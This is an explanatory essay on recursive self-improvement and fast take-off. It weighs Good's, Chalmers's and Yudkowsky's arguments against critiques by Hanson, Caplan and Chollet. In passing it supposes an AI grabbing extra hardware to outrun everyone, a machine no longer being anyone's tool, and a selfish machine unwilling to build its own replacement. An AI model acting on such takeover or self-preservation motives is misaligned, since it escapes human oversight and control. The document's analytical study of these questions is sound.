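# Recursive self-improvement: why an AI that can upgrade its own intelligence raises concern about a fast take-off

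## What are recursive self-improvement, bootstrapping and fast take-off?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. The term applies whether the AI alters itself or helps build a separate successor. Bootstrapping is the broader practice of repeatedly using the current version of a system to produce a better one, and programmers did this with ordinary software long before AI could write code. If each gain brings the next one sooner or makes it larger, the result is an intelligence explosion. A fast take-off is a rise in AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it that happens too quickly for institutions to respond.

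Much of the interest in recursive self-improvement comes from fear of a fast take-off. One reason for this fear, given by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that AI's capabilities could advance much faster than safety research and society's understanding of what is happening.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the idea its classic form. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put into a single paragraph runs roughly as follows:

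1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each improvement makes the next at least as easy. (Good leaves this step unstated.)
5. Conclusion: an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

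Good's argument supports only one step of self-improvement. People built the machine, and the machine is better than people at building machines, so it can build one better than itself. He gave no argument for the later steps and said only that they would "unquestionably" follow, which was too strong.

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls the missing step the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail if returns diminish. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above where they began. Intelligence might also have a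 ceiling, or more intelligent systems might be no better at design. For the argument to work, though, the thesis only has to hold for one family of systems, over enough steps (a hundred, say) to get far past the human level.

The speed of take-off depends on how long each generation takes to build as well as on the size of the gains. If each generation were as big an advance as the last but took twice as long to build, the machines would still become superintelligent eventually, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

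Some critics object to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers thinks the argument doesn't need this assumption. It only needs an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, because better programmers write better programs, including programs that write programs. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming skill. Such a correlation is easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy (Chalmers's example). Relying on a specific ability instead of general intelligence makes the argument more modest and easier to check.

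### The parts of an AI model

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic loosely modelled on nerve cells. A language model takes in text as a list of numbers and puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition to predict the next word.

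The architecture is the plan of that network: how many layers it has, what each one computes and which layers feed into which. Most language models use some variant of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. An architecture alone can do nothing useful. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. Training sets the weights automatically. A program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward the network for solving problems or for behaving as its makers want.

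Compute, or computing power, is needed to train a model, to run it once it is finished, and to test research ideas on a small scale before committing to a large training run. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, keeps notes for it and calls it repeatedly until it completes the job. With a scaffold, a model can work through a long programming project instead of just answering a question.

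### Upgrades that keep the architecture and upgrades that change it

Engineers can improve any one of these parts without changing the others, but whether they change the architecture matters a good deal for the argument about take-off.

A fixed-architecture upgrade improves a system without changing its basic design. Schooling does this for a person. A child who learns algebra can solve new problems, but her brain is still built to the plan in her genome. Similarly, further training changes an AI's weights but not the structure of its network. Extra chips, extra copies of the model and a better scaffold are also fixed-architecture upgrades.

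An architectural upgrade changes the design itself. For a person it would mean something like a redesigned cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain on which reasoning and language depend, and no one knows how to do that. For an AI it means a new network design, which engineers try out as part of their ordinary work. (The border is blurry in places. Whether a network with twice as many layers of the same kind has a new architecture or just more of the old one is largely a matter of taste.)

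Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written about Good's idea since the 1990s and considers both kinds of upgrade. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to build larger brains, faster brains or better mind designs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) uses a stricter definition in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. More memory or a faster processor will make almost any system perform better, but Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive improvement because it does not make the system better at improving itself, which requires new algorithms.

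This seems too strict, because an AI that does research twice as fast also improves itself faster, whether the speed comes from a clever algorithm or a bigger computer. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. Far more hardware might be enough to start runaway self-improvement, even without any new ideas.

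In the purest case, a mind gets faster but its design never changes. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that AIs as good at research as humans double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. At this rate, speed would become infinite after four years, but physical limits would stop the growth before then. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, so either could explode without the other, though the two work well together.

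### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who talk about recursive self-improvement may mean that AI can help improve AI, that the process accelerates, or that it moves too fast for humans to respond. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for the others.

AI can already help to improve AI. Ord's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Another is an AI that in 2022 found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a network's arithmetic. Ord deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where people still do nearly all the work or the gains fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense already exists, but we can't infer from this how fast AI will improve.

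Acceleration is a further claim, and bootstrapping often fails to deliver it. Take a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, and run it on its own code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more rounds it would gain nothing. Attempts to build machines that teach themselves went much the same way for decades. So many had run out of steam at a low level, as John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports, that researchers had a name for the hope of unlimited self-improvement: the "bootstrap fallacy". (Hall thought the verdict premature.)

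Even real acceleration may not last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that an intelligence explosion needs rapid growth to continue while intelligence rises by many factors of ten, and he uses world population as a cautionary example. A 1960 model had population reaching infinity in 2026 if its accelerating growth continued, but United Nations projections from 2019 have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

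Whether people can respond in time to a self-improving AI depends on how quickly it improves. Thorstad calculates that an intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is long enough for several changes of government. AI could also leave people behind without improving itself at all. Hall considered a human-level AI that, after ten more years of progress in chips at the pace then usual, would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

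### What "fast" has meant

In 2008 Yudkowsky took a fast take-off to mean one lasting weeks or hours rather than years or decades. *Hard Takeoff* compares the five million years in which the brains of human ancestors grew fivefold with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership, reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days and called a take-off of months or years "moderate". According to Thorstad, Bostrom thought it highly likely that a take-off would be either fast or moderate.

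Researchers now tend to discuss take-offs lasting months or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. The usual terms for take-off speed have not been adjusted to these timescales. A reference entry titled *AI Takeoff* classes anything that lasts years or decades as "soft", so it would call a two-year take-off soft, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Such a take-off might still be over before a legislature had passed its first law on the matter, which would make it fast relative to lawmaking.

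The length of a take-off also depends on where one starts counting. For this reason, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, gives a range of a few hours to a few years. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. The take-off therefore lasts a year and a half if counted from the beginning, but only a few days if counted from the thousandfold mark.

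### From Turing's child machine to the AI companies

In 1950, Turing suggested that programmers write a child's mind and then educate it, because he estimated that writing an adult mind directly would take sixty people fifty years. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, listed "self-improvement" as one of its seven topics.

Good made a version of the explosion argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), three years before his famous one. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then a baby Newton. He would then "teach it its own construction" and ask it for a better design, which he guessed would happen in 1978. By "explosive" development he meant development "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a looser standard than most later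 authors have used. Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He thought "specially bred men and women" would be the main hope of explosive progress if machines turned out to have a ceiling.

Good's 1965 paper described the ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought Good had understood the runaway process but passed over the worst of what might follow, since such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Yudkowsky (1999), who wanted to build one, took credit in a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, for the term "seed AI", meaning an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Ord cites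 a 2001 text by Yudkowsky for the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

By 2026 AI companies were using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" but didn't agree on what it meant. Some applied it to any case where AI helps improve models, and others only to AI that does the whole job autonomously, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision.

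Current AI development looks more like Good's chain of machines than like a seed AI. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, which neither the model nor anyone else can read and edit the way a programmer edits source code. So existing models write code and run experiments for the next model, people supervise the work, and a new training run produces that model. Yampolskiy would call this indirect improvement, and hesitates to call it self-improvement at all, because the software keeps getting better while the scientists stay the same.

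## Why does it matter that people cannot redesign their own brains?

An engineer today knows far more than the first farmers did and has much better tools, but her brain has the same parts, arranged in the same way. Learning how memory works does not let her redesign her own. An AI that could do AI research would not have this limitation, and Yudkowsky's main argument for a fast take-off starts from this difference. He made the argument in a series of essays in 2008, several of them during a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Their book of the debate has the fullest version.

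### What gets better, and what makes it better

Yudkowsky treats evolution and human thought as two kinds of search through a huge number of possible designs for the very few that work. Shaking up the parts of a car at random, for example, will almost certainly not produce a vehicle. In each case, he distinguishes what is being improved from what is improving it.

For most of the history of life, natural selection improved species. A cat is immensely complicated, but the process that produced it is fairly simple. Genes mutate and recombine, and animals with more useful genes leave more offspring. Cats do almost nothing to improve that process. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies.

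Humans pass on what they learn through language and writing, so their knowledge accumulates. They also design things much faster than evolution does. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. Once people could do this, technology got better and human brains made it better. The brain itself stayed almost exactly as it was. It was a fixed improver, which means something that improves other things without getting any better itself. (Yudkowsky calls this the "protected" level, by analogy with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs and that they cannot alter.)

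Progress can speed up even when the improver's own ability stays the same, because one discovery makes others easier. Yudkowsky compares this to jumping between islands when the good islands tend to lie near even better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands without getting any better at jumping.

An AI that improves AI would also get better at making further improvements. Suppose someone asks it to design a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, like writing a chess program. But if the AI stores its own memories in the old way, it can switch to the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that rewrites its own program, but the argument also applies to today's models, which help build their successors, as long as models that are better at research produce better models.

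### Sex, writing and science

Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, in which evolution itself improved. His standard example is sex, which mixes the genes of two parents and so brings together useful mutations that arose in different animals. This changed how evolution works as well as what it produced. He also counts DNA, and perhaps cells.

Changes to how evolution itself works are rare, but they may still be powerful. Evolution has no foresight, so a mutation that would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now will die out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two. Yudkowsky thinks a creative biologist could come up with five good improvements to evolution in five minutes.

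Writing and science are the exceptions, since they improve how people think. Yudkowsky thinks they are powerful enough to shape the course of history but have only a shallow effect on the brain. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not then always reason by it. No known training can turn a randomly chosen adult into Einstein, even though the genetic differences between them are small. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky argues that people underrate the brain's contribution because they can observe their own knowledge and methods but not the circuitry underneath.

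The chimpanzee example shows that science needs a human brain, but not that science adds little to what that brain can do. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had laboratories, and a research community with printing, statistics and computers is much better at making improvements than the same number of people without them. If what makes the improvements is the whole community rather than the single brain, it has not stayed fixed. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Hanson made the related point that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow, so the argument depends on how similar those cases are to an AI improving itself.

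### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Improving a thing is different from improving whatever does the improving. (This is a conceptual point.)
2. So far, the things that do the improving have hardly improved. (This is an empirical claim about evolution and the brain.)
3. An AI that makes AI better at research is improving the thing that does the improving. (This is true by definition, but whether anyone can build an AI that does it unaided is an empirical question.)
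4. So past rates of progress are a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve. (This is an inference from the earlier steps.)
5. Better minds can keep finding large enough improvements for the process to sustain itself. (Empirical.)
6. Each round takes little time by human standards. (Empirical.)
7. Conclusion: take-off is fast.

The first four steps only give a reason to expect the future to differ from the past. They could all be true even if an AI improved itself slightly and then stopped. The prediction of a *fast* take-off depends on the claims about returns and time, which are much harder to establish.

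Yudkowsky illustrates the fourth step with an exchange he had with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a graph in which the computing power that $1,000 buys grew at a steady pace, matching first one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once machines that powerful were designing the chips. Kurzweil suggested that chip design might get harder just as fast as the designers got more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky finds no reason to expect such a coincidence. The trend reflects how fast human engineers improved chips, so engineers who thought faster should improve them faster.

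He compares this to the Lucas critique, a well-known argument in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship no longer held. Even a very regular trend can break when its cause changes, but the Lucas critique cannot predict how large the break will be.

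### Spending the interest or reinvesting it

Yudkowsky uses a bond that pays $10 a year to explain the effect of closing the loop. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, each payment is larger than the last. In the first case, the total is *y = mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the rate of return. In the second, the rate of growth depends on the amount already accumulated, so *dy/dt = my*. The solution is the exponential curve of compound interest, *y = e^(mt)* for a starting value of 1.

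To compare the two, start both at 1 and set *m* to 0.1 a year:

| Years | Fixed improver, 1 + 0.1*t* | Reinvesting improver, *e^(0.1t)* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 50 | 6 | 148 |

Two improvers start with the same ability and the same rate of return, but only one reinvests its gains. After a year they have made almost the same progress, but after fifty years the one that reinvests is about 25 times as far along as the other.

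The bond example shows only that feedback can change the shape of growth. Yudkowsky doesn't think its first column describes human history or its second the future of AI. He thinks that evolution, a fixed process, improved brains at a steady or slightly increasing rate, and that fixed human brains then made technology grow exponentially or a little faster, because knowledge and wealth help produce more of themselves. A self-improving AI would add another feedback loop to these. He also doubts that anyone can describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like the ones used here.

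### Must the loop fizzle or explode?

From this picture Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion, that a self-improving AI should either "flatline or blow up".

He had examples of the first outcome. One is the kind of program Yampolskiy described, which makes other programs faster but soon gains nothing more from being run on itself. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, got a little further. Some of its revised rules worked better and produced a few more improvements before the process stopped. Yudkowsky argues that these programs stalled because they were far weaker than the people who wrote them and could make only a few improvements.

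Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI's attempts to improve itself would either stall or, if it was good enough at AI research, produce improvements that led to more improvements, and progress would run away. A steady rise at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He admitted some loopholes. For instance, the returns might change just past the human level, or intelligent designers might face diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

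More growth laws allow a gradual take-off than he suggests. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of ability instead of to ability itself, so that an improver four times as good works only twice as fast. Starting from 1 with the same *m* of 0.1, it reaches about 12 after fifty years, which is twice as far as the fixed improver gets but far short of 148. Its growth slows from 10% a year to about 3% but never stops. Ord notes that every power between 0 and 1 gives growth that is faster than linear and slower than exponential. Exactly exponential growth needs a precise balance, but a gradual take-off could follow any of these powers without fine tuning.

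By 2013 Yudkowsky had another reason to expect few cases in the middle. An AI making slow but significant progress is also getting better at making progress, so it should be moving towards the explosive region. This argument holds only if the AI gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they become harder to find. In the square-root case, the AI improves forever, but its percentage growth falls the whole time.

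### Exponential growth can be slow

The other difficulty is that the argument about feedback doesn't establish how fast the exponential growth would be. With *m* at 0.01 instead of 0.1, fifty years of reinvestment turn 1 into 1.65, compared with 1.5 for the fixed improver. At that rate, reaching 148 takes five centuries. With *m* at 1 it takes five years, and with *m* at 100 about eighteen days.

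Yudkowsky makes the same point in a footnote. By one estimate, better methods alone, without more workers or machines, raised economic output in rich countries by about 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century. That is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 92 years.

His favourite illustration of how much the speed can vary is the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let it run for twenty-eight minutes before shutting it down. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the other neutrons alone had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

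Two nuclear chain reactions with the same return per neutron can differ in speed by a factor of about 1,200 because they have different generation times, the time it takes to complete one turn of the loop. Ord considers generation time a neglected but pivotal quantity for intelligence explosions, and he expects many of the loops in AI research to take months or years. An AI that has to wait for a training run or a new chip factory would improve at a pace more like the reaction in Fermi's pile than the one in a bomb.

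In 2008, Yudkowsky replied to readers that only a narrow range of speeds of AI improvement would look gradual to people, just as only a narrow range of the temperatures found in the universe suits life. But people design the first versions, pay for them and supply the chips, so an AI's speed isn't a random draw from all possible speeds. Improvement starts at a human pace and would have to speed up from there before it stopped looking gradual.

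The 2013 paper gives a better reason to expect speed, because an AI can choose among ways to improve. A gain of 0.1% every hour, reinvested each time, would multiply the original more than six thousand times in a year, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold over the same period. An AI should therefore prefer quick software changes or renting more computers over waiting for new factories. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the hourly gains continuing, and nobody knows whether they would. Yudkowsky himself allowed that the stretch before superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

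### Cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats self-improvement as an investment problem. Cognitive reinvestment means using the results of thinking to get more or better thinking. An AI might write a better learning algorithm or earn money to rent more computers, and either would help it make its next improvement.

People reinvest too, but with fewer options. A company can spend its profits on more researchers, but it can't hire one whose brain is three times the usual size. Yudkowsky suspects that adding more minds, the option open to people, helps least, that making minds larger or faster helps more, and that designing them better helps most. No number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist, and hiring twice as many people doesn't halve the length of a project in which each step depends on the one before.

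The most persuasive form of the fixed-improver argument restates I. J. Good's missing step as a question about returns. It assumes only that nobody could use the gains from farming, science or computers to build a better brain, which is compatible with human thinking having improved in other ways.

How much this matters depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three cases, using the multiplication factor from Fermi's pile:

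- **Below one, an "intelligence fizzle".** Each equal gain costs exponentially more effort. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one did, and AIs would hardly be worth building.
- **Slightly above one, an "intelligence combustion".** AI speeds up the world economy, which might double every month to every year, but no single system races ahead. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
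- **Far above one, with quick reinvestment, an "intelligence explosion".** An AI improves its software or takes over more hardware and leaves everyone else behind.

He warns against picking a favourite historical trend and applying it to AI. Searching more deeply in chess takes exponentially more computing power, for example, but better chess programs running on much less hardware have also beaten older ones. His main evidence that returns on better minds are high comes from human evolution.

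### The evidence from hominid evolution

Hominids, in Yudkowsky's sense, are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. If better hominid brains had become exponentially harder for evolution to find, each advance should have taken far longer than the one before. By his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. He admits that species names don't mark equal steps in intelligence, so the dates prove little by themselves. But brain size plotted against time also looks like a straight line or a slight upward curve, and he thinks tools and campfires show a similar pattern.

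The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking were of little further use, evolution should favor saving that energy and shrinking the brain. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made additional brain tissue more worth having. Economists know the same effect as the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

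This is good evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to the human level, but it doesn't show how large they were. There are signs that they may have levelled off since. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so selection for bigger brains has probably been weak in recent times. Difficult births are one possible reason, though Yudkowsky doubts that human heads are right at the limit. Another is that extra intelligence stopped leading to more children. A third, which would be worse for his argument, is that extra brain tissue stopped adding much intelligence.

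Selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger over time, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their survival depended on having good ones. Steady progress could then conceal diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection pressure almost certainly increased, but thinks genetics limits how much this can explain. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of 100,000 it takes some 770 generations to do so. Mutations with much smaller benefits would mostly disappear, so each one that spread must still have provided a fair advantage.

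If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny advantage in intelligence can lead to many more children. An AI trying to solve a research problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better.

A different objection is that humans may owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to a single event. Once hominids could share knowledge through language, each generation could build on the last, and an AI can't gain that ability a second time. Yudkowsky takes this seriously but answers that a species this young is unlikely to have passed every important threshold already, especially when people still can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another or rewrite their own circuitry. This is a reasonable basis for expecting further gains, but it doesn't show how large they would be.

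We could only have evolved on a planet where evolution succeeded, so our history may make the task look easier than it was. Yudkowsky uses the example of many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, every one of which takes longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if some are ten times as hard as others. By this reasoning, the very improbable steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly across Earth's history. The last few million years are too short to plausibly contain such a step, so this kind of luck probably does not distort the hominid record much, though it could have hidden a very difficult step earlier on.

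Yudkowsky thinks that if evolution could improve brains easily, engineers probably could too, because they can plan ahead and reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely rotating wheel. He concludes that improving a mind should be easier for engineers than for evolution at every stage. That seems right for most of the way up to the human level, but engineers might still make the easy improvements quickly and then slow down. The fossil record stops at the human level, where evidence matters most to the argument.

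Evolution also did not get better at improving brains as brains improved. *Homo erectus* did not help design modern humans, so fossils can show how brains respond to steady outside pressure, but not what happens when better brains are better at designing brains.

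## Does the human record count against the argument?

People have spent thousands of years improving their tools, institutions and methods of thinking. If getting better at making improvements speeds up progress as much as Yudkowsky believes, human history should show some sign of it, and several critics have looked for one.

### Hanson's historical test

Robin Hanson tried to turn Yudkowsky's picture into a prediction about the past. *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, which Hanson wrote during their 2008 exchange, ranks innovations by how deep they go:

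1. **A new kind of improver**, such as natural selection or human brains with culture. Growth should have jumped most when these appeared.
2. **A change to how an existing improver works**, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science among people. These should have caused much smaller jumps.
3. **An ordinary innovation that makes others easier.** The jumps here should be smaller still.

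The fossil record does not fit this ranking well. On the list Hanson used, its main events are the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), threadlike bacteria (3.5), single cells with a nucleus (1.8), sexual reproduction among such cells (1.1) and animals (0.6). Only cells and sex appear in his ranking at all, both at the second level, and the arrival of human culture is hardly noticeable by comparison. Hanson puts little weight on this because the record is so patchy. (One reader objected that people did leave a mark, since North America lost its largest mammals at about the time humans arrived.)

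Better data exist for the last three big jumps in growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Hanson measures growth by population and the use of resources, and finds that the growth rate rose by a similar factor each time. Yudkowsky's view implies that the first jump should have been by far the largest.

Writing and scientific thinking also don't seem to have caused the shifts to farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Hanson thinks farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without achieving much. He guesses that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

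In the book of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky replies that such changes can take a very long time to have their effect. The first farmers helped improve human thinking, but only through a long chain of consequences. Sowing seeds didn't improve anyone's brain directly, but farming fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, their surplus crops supported cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing.

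Yudkowsky also objects to measuring progress by growth. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy than the old kind and is 20% better at hunting. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves will replace the old ones, and there will be fewer wolves than before. He would rather measure how quickly a useful new adaptation replaces an old one, but fossils rarely show this.

Hanson asked in reply why a future change to the improver should cause a speed-up if past ones didn't. This is a good question. Yudkowsky's response is that changes to the improver are rare, so most of history consists of one ordinary discovery leading to another, sometimes with enormous effects. But when he goes through the fossil list himself, he decides that whether cells changed evolution itself is a matter of taste. His theory is flexible enough to fit almost any history, so history can't give it much support.

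Hanson's test refutes the simple rule that deeper changes always bring bigger jumps. Yudkowsky says he never held that rule, and none of the test cases involves an improver that could redesign itself, since even scientific progress did not change the brain's design. Hanson's strongest remaining criticism is that being able to change your own design is not the same as knowing which changes would help. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, makes a similar distinction. An AI might change how it improves itself, and even get better at improving for a few generations, without any lasting acceleration.

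Hanson's reading of history also suggests that change could be fast. He thought the next big transition might leave the world economy doubling every month. Yudkowsky complained that this forecast was the same whatever the next big invention was. He thought monthly doubling was far too slow for a self-improving AI and far too fast for, say, a series of drugs that each added five IQ points.

### Engelbart's attempt to bootstrap human ability

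The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to do deliberately what Hanson looked for in history. His 1962 plan, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was to build computer tools that made people better at intellectual work, including building computer tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the results, which included the first mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and text that several people could edit.

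Hanson used Engelbart to test an imaginary business plan in which a company called UberTool finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson says tools do go through such bursts of mutual improvement, but the bursts usually end quickly, and no more than three in history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

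If anyone could have made UberTool work, Engelbart should have. He understood very early how computers could help to improve computers, and he had a skilled team. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson can tell, the team's tools never made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

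Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's project failed to take off because its cycle of improvement never extended to the human brain. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but a mouse doesn't help a writer think of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into using the typewriter rather than into thinking, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%.

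The team was also tiny compared with the outside world. Yudkowsky imagines tools that make it 50% more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10% and then one of 1%. The total gain is about 67%, too little to match an outside world with a thousand times as many people. If a team makes only 1% of the technology it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

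Giving human researchers computers that run twice as fast helps them a little, but if an AI does the research itself, making it run twice as fast should help much more. Hanson found this model too stark because it leaves out most of what economists include in even simple models of growth. He also noted that the economy is already full of loops in which things improve one another without growth accelerating.

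Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about an AI that can do all the work of research, but it is a reason to expect less from an AI that can do only part of it. For example, if programming were a fifth of the work and an AI made it instantaneous, research would go only 25% faster.

Hanson's point about communities has also held up. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post that checks the predictions both men made in the debate, finds that Hanson was right about how easily improvements would spread from one AI project to another. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to be too different for improvements to transfer. Most developers now use neural networks, usually transformers, so a better transformer helps nearly everyone. This sharing makes it harder for one team to get far ahead of the others, but if anything it speeds up the field as a whole.

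### Clever people and steady science

The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that cleverness leads to more cleverness at all. He observed at Econlib (2013) that adults with high IQs don't usually get cleverer as they age, and neither do those who spend their careers studying intelligence. If they can't do it, he asked, who can? He also argued that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world.

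Caplan's readers gave two replies that seem to contradict each other. Some said that clever people do make themselves cleverer, by learning how to study and by using pencil, paper and computers. Others said that people can't, because they have no effective way to change how their brains work, while an AI that could edit its own code would. Both groups were right, because the first meant fixed-architecture upgrades, which people make all their lives, and the second meant architectural upgrades, which people can't make. Caplan's observation is what we would expect of a mind that can't change its own design, so it is weak evidence about a mind that can.

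Caplan's second argument, that improvement would level off, is probably right, but it doesn't settle much because the point at which it levels off matters. A mind that stopped improving once it was a hundred times as fast as a person would still fit his prediction.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, makes a stronger case by looking at science as a whole. Science improves itself, because discoveries lead to computers and the internet, which help scientists make more discoveries. But Chollet thinks its progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he mentions as evidence a study that asked experts to rate the importance of discoveries from the past century or more. The ratings showed no upward trend in physics, biology or medicine.

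In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) had already built a simple model of why this might happen. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each uses 100 units of effort to make the most valuable set of remaining discoveries she can. On average, the first researcher collects 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

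He then imagines an AI that rewrites itself with each discovery it makes about intelligence. The more it knows, the faster it works. But because each discovery adds less than the last, its total knowledge and speed both approach a limit. Progress then dwindles towards nothing unless someone keeps giving it exponentially more computing power.

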